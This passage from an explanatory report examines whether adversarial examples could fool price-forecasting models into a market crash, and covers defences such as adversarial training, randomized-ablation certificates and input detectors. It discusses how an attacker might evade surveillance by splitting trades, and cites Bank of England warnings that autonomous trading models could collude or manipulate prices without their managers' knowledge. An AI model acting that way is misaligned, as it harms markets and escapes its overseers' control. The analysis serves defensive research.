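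### Would ordinary trading undo the example?

Share prices move constantly, so other traders might erase the attacker's changes before any model reads them. The changes Nehemya and colleagues used were smaller than a normal one-minute move, so this could happen quickly.

Hofweber and colleagues reply that an attacker might need to change several prices only at a single moment, which leaves little time for interference. They add that if the attack takes longer, the attacker can revise the plan as other prices move, because many different examples would work. A universal perturbation might also tolerate changes in the rest of the market, though they expect it to be less effective. And the attacker can try again after a failure.

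There is some evidence that an adversarial example can still work as the market changes. Goldblum and colleagues built order schedules that fooled models on minutes of trading not used to build the schedules. But the schedules failed most of the time, and the recorded market could not react to the orders. Hofweber and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has properly studied an attack that adapts as the market moves.

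Each new attempt also costs money and leaves more trading records for investigators to find.

### Do private models resemble the attacker's model?

Like Ilyas and colleagues, Hofweber and colleagues attribute transfer to the fragile patterns that models learn from similar data. They expect examples to transfer well between forecasting models, even ones with different designs, because past prices and economic statistics are public.

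The image results are less encouraging for an attacker who wants to cause a crash, which requires a particular false forecast. Examples designed to produce a particular wrong output rarely transferred between image networks unless the attacker used several surrogate models and large changes. Faint changes to only a few pixels also transferred poorly.

Transfer between financial models has worked better, but in easier conditions. The networks that Nehemya and colleagues attacked shared training data and code, and Goldblum and colleagues gave all their models the same kind of input. A real firm may add data it has bought or collected, predict over a different period, or retrain its model every night. Zeng and colleagues note that private data and systems make it hard for researchers to reproduce results in finance. An attacker who wants to check a surrogate has the same difficulty.

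This premise could become more plausible if many firms buy the same model from one supplier or adapt the same public one, because an attacker could then obtain a close copy of their models.

### Would the fall continue?

Other investors might end the fall by buying once prices had dropped. Hofweber and colleagues accept that buyers would undo the losses if they knew the cause, but argue that it would be hard to discover because the forecasts would have come true, the attacker could have moved each share price separately, and hardly anyone is looking for such an attack.

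In April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. US shares lost about $136 billion in value within a minute, but recovered within minutes, once it was clear that the report was false. Traders could not be reassured in this way about a fall with no visible cause.

But investors can buy without knowing why a price fell, as long as they believe the shares are worth more than they cost. A fall with no bad news behind it may look like a bargain. In their reply, Hofweber and colleagues therefore explain why a recovery might be slower, but not why it wouldn't happen. They acknowledge that the drop could be brief or lead to a recession, and that nobody can predict which.

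Trading halts would also hinder such an attempt. US exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day. The pause gives people time to question what their models are doing, but it doesn't correct the models, which may still predict a fall when trading resumes. Hofweber and colleagues don't analyse halts in detail and say only that it is hard to predict which safeguards would limit the damage.

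Surveillance might catch the attacker, though perhaps too late. Hofweber and colleagues think the attack would be hard to detect because several investors could split the trades. They concede that a burst of trading that stops at an exact price might look suspicious.

Research on spoofing suggests that manipulation can be hard to spot but can sometimes be detected. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) explains that fake orders can hide among the many updates to an order book. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) presents a model that picked out suspicious orders, including orders stacked at several prices. It also found that a large order far from the best price can still move prices briefly, so a monitor that watches only the best prices would miss some manipulation. Neither paper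 tested detection of the completed trades that a Black Tuesday attack would use.

### What regulators have said

Regulators have worried mostly about models that cause trouble by accident. In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England warned that firms might increasingly hold similar positions because they use the same few models or data sets, or because their own designs converge. They might then all sell together in a crisis. The Bank reported that herding and market concentration was the top risk named in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) consultation on generative AI in capital markets.

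The Bank also considered manipulation by the models themselves. An autonomous model might learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make one more likely. Models might also collude or manipulate prices without their managers' intent or knowledge. But the Bank noted that AI could also improve firms' risk management and make forced sales less likely.

There is little data for judging these risks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from different countries, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Most respondents collected data on how firms use AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. In 2024, the FSB had listed such correlations as a vulnerability and warned that generative AI could help people spread disinformation in financial markets.

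In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was simulating herding during sell-offs, Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

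Breeden said in June that the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. She raised the possibility of market-wide switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Such a switch could also help against a deliberate attack, since it would respond to what the models do regardless of the cause.

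Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports Hall's November 2026 warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month, which also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

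These warnings partly support the first, fourth and fifth premises of the Black Tuesday argument, at least as future possibilities. They are not evidence that small changes to a few prices could set off the selling.

### Has anyone done it?

Nobody appears to have documented a case of someone moving a real market with a realised adversarial example. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because trading firms rarely explain their losses in public and a successful attack might look like an ordinary fall.

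Spoofing is the closest documented practice. Before researchers built adversarial examples for trading models, people placed misleading orders by hand with a similar aim, to mislead other traders about where the price is going by changing what they see. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that orders chosen by an optimiser may be harder to detect than a human spoofer's, but they did not test their orders against a surveillance system.

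## Can models be made resistant?

Engineers can make image classifiers much harder to fool, though far from immune. The most reliable method, adversarial training, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and requires a great deal of computing. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a network that resists faint changes to every pixel usually still fails when an attacker recolours twenty pixels. Models that forecast prices are harder to protect, because a small change in a price can carry real information.

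### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, a network learns from damaging versions of its training pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss L most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find parameters θ that keep the average loss low despite the attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with PGD. In Bartoldson and colleagues' set-up, one training step goes as follows:

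1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 pictures with their correct labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the limit to each picture.
3. Run ten steps of PGD against the current network, moving each value by 2/255 per step.
4. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, still using the correct labels.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.

The attack reverses non-robust features in every batch, so they stop helping the network predict the label. It has to start again for each batch because the previous update changed the network. A model trained on a fixed set of old adversarial examples may only learn to recognise those examples, as seems to have happened in the Lending Club study.

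Bartoldson and colleagues also used a variant called TRADES. Its loss has two terms, one for wrong answers on unaltered pictures and one for changes in the network's output under attack. A setting controls the balance between them.

### The best results and what they cost

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, from Bartoldson and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ordinary network scores 0%, and the original method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

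The winning network classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, 1.1 percentage points less than the leaderboard's ordinary network. But that gap understates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the winner is far larger and was trained on 300 million extra artificial pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These averages are approximate because Bunzel estimated the ordinary accuracy from a related design for about half of the networks. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%, so the winning network makes about twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

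Adversarial training also requires much more computation. Using a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much, and Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations for pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. From training many smaller networks, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as computation increased. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That forecast extends the trend to about a billion times the computation of their largest experiment and assumes that methods don't improve.

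Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered pictures that the best network got wrong. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original object, and some showed a different one. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The group of judges was small, but the result suggests 8/255 is too loose a limit for some CIFAR-10 pictures.

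Training against a one-step attack saves computation, but the network may learn to resist only that attack and fail against stronger ones, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), about half of the runs of one fast method collapsed this way. With a safeguard added, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If each run had an even chance of collapsing, all four would avoid it by luck about one time in sixteen, so the result is encouraging but only limited evidence that the safeguard works.

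### Training against changes to a few pixels

Sparse adversarial training follows the same loop but replaces ordinary PGD with an attack that changes only a few pixels. *Sparse-PGD* uses 20 steps of its own attack on each batch and lets the attack change more pixels in training than in the final test. It also switches randomly between the attack's two ways of computing gradients, because each finds changes that the other misses.

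The next table gives results from the same paper for CIFAR-10 networks, in per cent. The last column shows robust accuracy when sparse-AutoAttack changes 20 pixels. PGD₀ is an older sparse attack.

| Trained against | Networks | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Dense changes, ℓ∞ | 4 | 84.6 to 92.4 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| Dense changes, ℓ2 | 4 | 89.8 to 95.2 | 4.9 to 14.1 |
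| Limited total change, ℓ1 | 2 | 76.2 to 80.7 | 16.8 to 16.9 |
| Sparse changes, PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5 to 90.0 | 2.4 to 4.5 |
| Sparse changes, sparse PGD | 2 | 84.5 to 89.8 | 36.2 to 61.7 |

Two networks trained against PGD₀, a weak attack, kept 56.0% and 61.1% robust accuracy when tested with PGD₀ but had almost no protection against stronger attacks. Training with sparse PGD helped far more, but the GRS attack later lowered the better network's robust accuracy to 58.0%.

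Training on dense perturbations covers a different region of the input space from the one sparse attacks use. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, no value changes by more than about 0.03, so training never includes a pixel that has been turned from black to white. Changing 20 pixels completely can produce an ℓ2 change of up to 7.7, while a dense change within the limit reaches at most 1.74.

The two kinds of protection can also conflict. To resist faint changes across many pixels, a model should ignore weak patterns and rely on strong ones, even if only a few pixels carry them. But relying on so few pixels makes it easier to fool with large changes to those pixels, so resisting that kind of change requires using many pixels. Kantchelian and colleagues found this conflict in boosted trees, which became easier to fool with changes to many pixels after being trained to resist changes to a few.

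Adversarial training against sparse attacks is also harder to do with little compute. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) cut the training attack from 20 steps to one. Robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0% for the network called sAT, and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

One reason is the shape of the set of permitted changes. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the midpoint between two permitted changes is also permitted, so an attack can move smoothly from one to the other. Under a one-pixel limit, the midpoint between a change to the top left pixel and a change to the bottom right pixel alters both pixels, which breaks the limit, so the attack has to jump from one change to the other.

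The jumps also disturb the training itself. A tiny adjustment to the parameters can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging, and the gradient that guides training then changes abruptly. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound of the form

‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B.

Here L is the loss under attack, and B grows with the distance between the worst perturbations for the two sets of parameters. Making θ₁ and θ₂ almost equal shrinks the first term but does not necessarily shrink B. On a CIFAR-10 image, two 20-pixel perturbations can be about 11 apart in ℓ2 distance, while two dense perturbations that change each value by at most 8/255 can be at most 3.5 apart.

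Zhong and colleagues tested whether a one-step attack goes wrong by picking the wrong pixels or by changing them by the wrong amount. Their network trained with this attack classified 77.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and 90.4% of pictures altered by the attack, so it had apparently learned to use the alterations as clues. When they scaled the same changes down, accuracy never fell below 69.1%. Sparse-AutoAttack, which picks different pixels, reduced it to 0%, so the one-step attack was choosing the wrong pixels. Letting the one-step attack change up to 120 pixels in training did not help, and accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped to 32.5%.

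One remedy makes the loss smoother by replacing all-or-nothing labels with softer ones, such as "mostly cat", and using a TRADES-style loss. This reportedly prevents the collapse and closes much of the gap to 20-step training.

### Guarantees against a few altered pixels

An attack can show that a model is weak, but its failure can't prove that the model is robust. A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's label for a particular picture. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes certificates as lower bounds on robustness and attacks as upper bounds.

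Randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, provides certificates against sparse changes:

1. Make many copies of the picture. In each one, keep a random set of k pixels and mark the rest as missing.
2. Classify every copy with a network trained on such incomplete pictures.
3. Output the label that gets the most votes.

An altered pixel can affect only the copies that keep it. If the picture has N pixels and the attacker alters r of them, the share of copies that keep at least one altered pixel is

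Δ = 1 − C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from N. For a CIFAR-10 picture with N = 1,024, k = 50 and r = 5, the fraction equals

(974/1,024) × (973/1,023) × (972/1,022) × (971/1,021) × (970/1,020) ≈ 0.778,

so Δ is about 22.2%. The other 77.8% of copies look exactly as they would have without the attack, and their votes stay the same. At worst, the winning label loses 22.2 percentage points. If it started with more than 72.2% of the votes, it still has a majority, whichever five pixels the attacker picks and whatever colours they use.

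A smaller share can be enough when the other votes are split among several labels. The attacker can move at most 22.2 percentage points from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 44.4 points is safe. For example, a label with 60% of the votes would still win if the runner-up had 10%.

The table shows the share of votes that guarantees a label for different numbers of kept and altered pixels.

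| Pixels altered | 50 pixels kept | 20 pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 59.4% |
| 13 | 98.0% | 72.7% |
| 20 | Never enough | 82.8% |

Keeping fewer pixels makes each copy less likely to contain an altered one, but also harder to classify. To certify a label against 20 altered pixels, the network might have to recognise a cat from 2% of the picture. There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the vote share is an estimate from a sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The certificate does not protect against a faint change to every pixel, because such a change affects every copy.

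The same reasoning can protect a table of data. Suppose a lender splits 28 columns into seven groups of four, trains a separate model on each group and lets the seven models vote. An altered column can change only one vote, so if all seven agree, an attacker has to alter at least four columns to change the result. Income, debts and the debt-to-income ratio should go into the same group, because a false income changes the ratio too.

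For a forecast, the lender can use the median of the seven predictions instead of a vote. If the predictions are 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 103 and 104, the median is 100. An attacker who alters two columns can corrupt at most two predictions, so the median stays between 98 and 103. This guarantee requires limiting each model to four columns, which may make its predictions less accurate.

### Why many defences failed

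Many published defences made attacks harder to compute without making the model much more robust. For example, suppose the owner of the five-value toy model adds a step that rounds each input value to the nearest 0.1. Tiny changes to the inputs no longer change the score, so the gradient is zero and FGSM can't use it to choose which way to change each input.

An attacker can get around the rounding by ignoring it when computing the gradient. That gradient still shows which value is most influential, x₄. Raising x₄ from 0.40 to 0.46 makes it round to 0.5, and the score falls from 0.05 to −0.25. Rounding even makes some inputs more fragile. If x₄ were 0.449, raising it by 0.002 would have the same effect as raising it by 0.1.

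*RobustBench* counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and warns that it is often unclear which methods really work. It therefore excludes three kinds of defence that tend to obstruct gradients:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero.
- Models that behave randomly, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, which makes the gradient hard to trace.

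It makes an exception for defences with concrete provable guarantees. Randomized ablation also uses randomness, but its guarantee doesn't depend on how well an attacker can follow the gradient.

Some defences that met the rules still failed. Four methods published in 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% on the RobustBench leaderboard. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% after more attempts, most of them with a random search that doesn't use gradients.

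A more recent case is MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. When its developers added it to the leading CIFAR-10 network, the AutoAttack score rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, which looked like a new record. A stronger attack then replaced the suppression step with a smoother one when computing the gradient, and the score fell to 73.10%, below the network's original score. On two other networks, one of them with 100 classes, MeanSparse also raised the AutoAttack score, and the stronger attack again brought it below the original.

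A defence therefore needs a test by an attacker who knows how it works.

### Detecting altered energy data

Another option is to leave the model alone and look for suspicious inputs. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* introduces a detector for energy forecasters that accept series of any length. An attacker usually designs a perturbation for the full series, so it may work differently on part of the series. The detector looks for such differences:

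1. Split the series into several shorter ones, for example by taking every fourth reading from different starting points.
2. Make a forecast from each.
3. Measure how closely the forecasts agree, using the correlation between them.
4. Raise an alarm if the agreement falls below a threshold set on normal data.

The researchers tested the detector on an attack that altered 40% of the time steps, using hourly electricity consumption in northern Illinois and the foundation model TimesFM. The detector missed 1.0% of the altered series and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the normal ones. When the attack altered every time step, the detector missed 1.9%. Judging by these percentages, the test set seems to have had about 100 series, so the difference between the two miss rates may be a single series.

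The false alarms could be a problem in daily use. The researchers chose a threshold that should have flagged 1% of normal series, but it flagged nearly 6%. An operator who made a new forecast every hour would get more than one false alarm a day. In other tests, with different data, models and settings, the detector missed between 0% and 8.7% of altered series. In one of these tests, on the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars, it missed 2.9% of altered series and wrongly flagged 2.9% of normal ones.

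The researchers argue that the detector would work even against an attacker who knows about it, because the defender can choose at random how to split the series. They treat the 40% attack as a test of this, but that attack doesn't try to keep the forecasts in agreement. An attacker could look for changes that push the forecasts from many different splits in the same direction.

A simpler attack might also work. Anand and Pappas fooled a forecaster by multiplying its whole input window by a constant. If the forecasts from the shorter series all grow by the same factor, their correlation doesn't change, so the detector would not flag the attack. The researchers also tried measures based on the distance between forecasts, which would reflect the change in scale, but did not test them against this kind of attack.

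### Protecting price forecasters

Hofweber and colleagues consider three defences for financial models (adversarial training, smoothing and detection) and find none reassuring. They did not test any of the three, so their assessments rest mostly on reasoning and on evidence from other kinds of data.

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small changes in its inputs. This makes sense for photographs, because a small change doesn't alter what they show. But a small move in a share price may be the first sign of a larger one, and a model that ignores it could forecast less well. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that investors would accept worse forecasts every day to guard against an attack that may never happen.

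Price models have little accuracy to lose. The networks that Nehemya and colleagues attacked were right about 67% of the time on a test where guessing scores 50%. Losing 7.59 points, the average loss on CIFAR-10, would remove nearly half of that advantage of about 17 points. The models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked beat guessing by only a few points and could lose their whole advantage. Nobody has shown that price models would lose the same amount, but even a much smaller loss could matter to a trader.

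Smoothing the prices before the model reads them takes less computation, and it should work best against changes to only a few prices. Suppose the model reads the median of the last five one-minute prices. If four are $100 and an attacker pushes the fifth to $110, the median stays at $100. But if the price really rises to $110 and stays there, the median doesn't move until the third minute. That delay hurts a model that forecasts the next five minutes much more than one that forecasts the next month. Smoothing also does little against an attack that nudges every price in the same direction, since the median moves with them.

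Surveillance has the advantage of not changing the forecasts. The kind that would help depends on how the attacker works. If someone tampers with a firm's data feed, the firm can compare its prices with a second supplier's. That check fails against a realised example, where the attacker moves the real prices by trading, because every supplier reports the same prices. Someone then has to detect the attacker's trades, which may be difficult. An exchange or regulator is better placed to do this than a single trading firm, since it can see who placed each order.

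A company whose shares come under attack has even fewer options, because the models that forecast its share price belong to investment firms. The company can't retrain those models or smooth their inputs.
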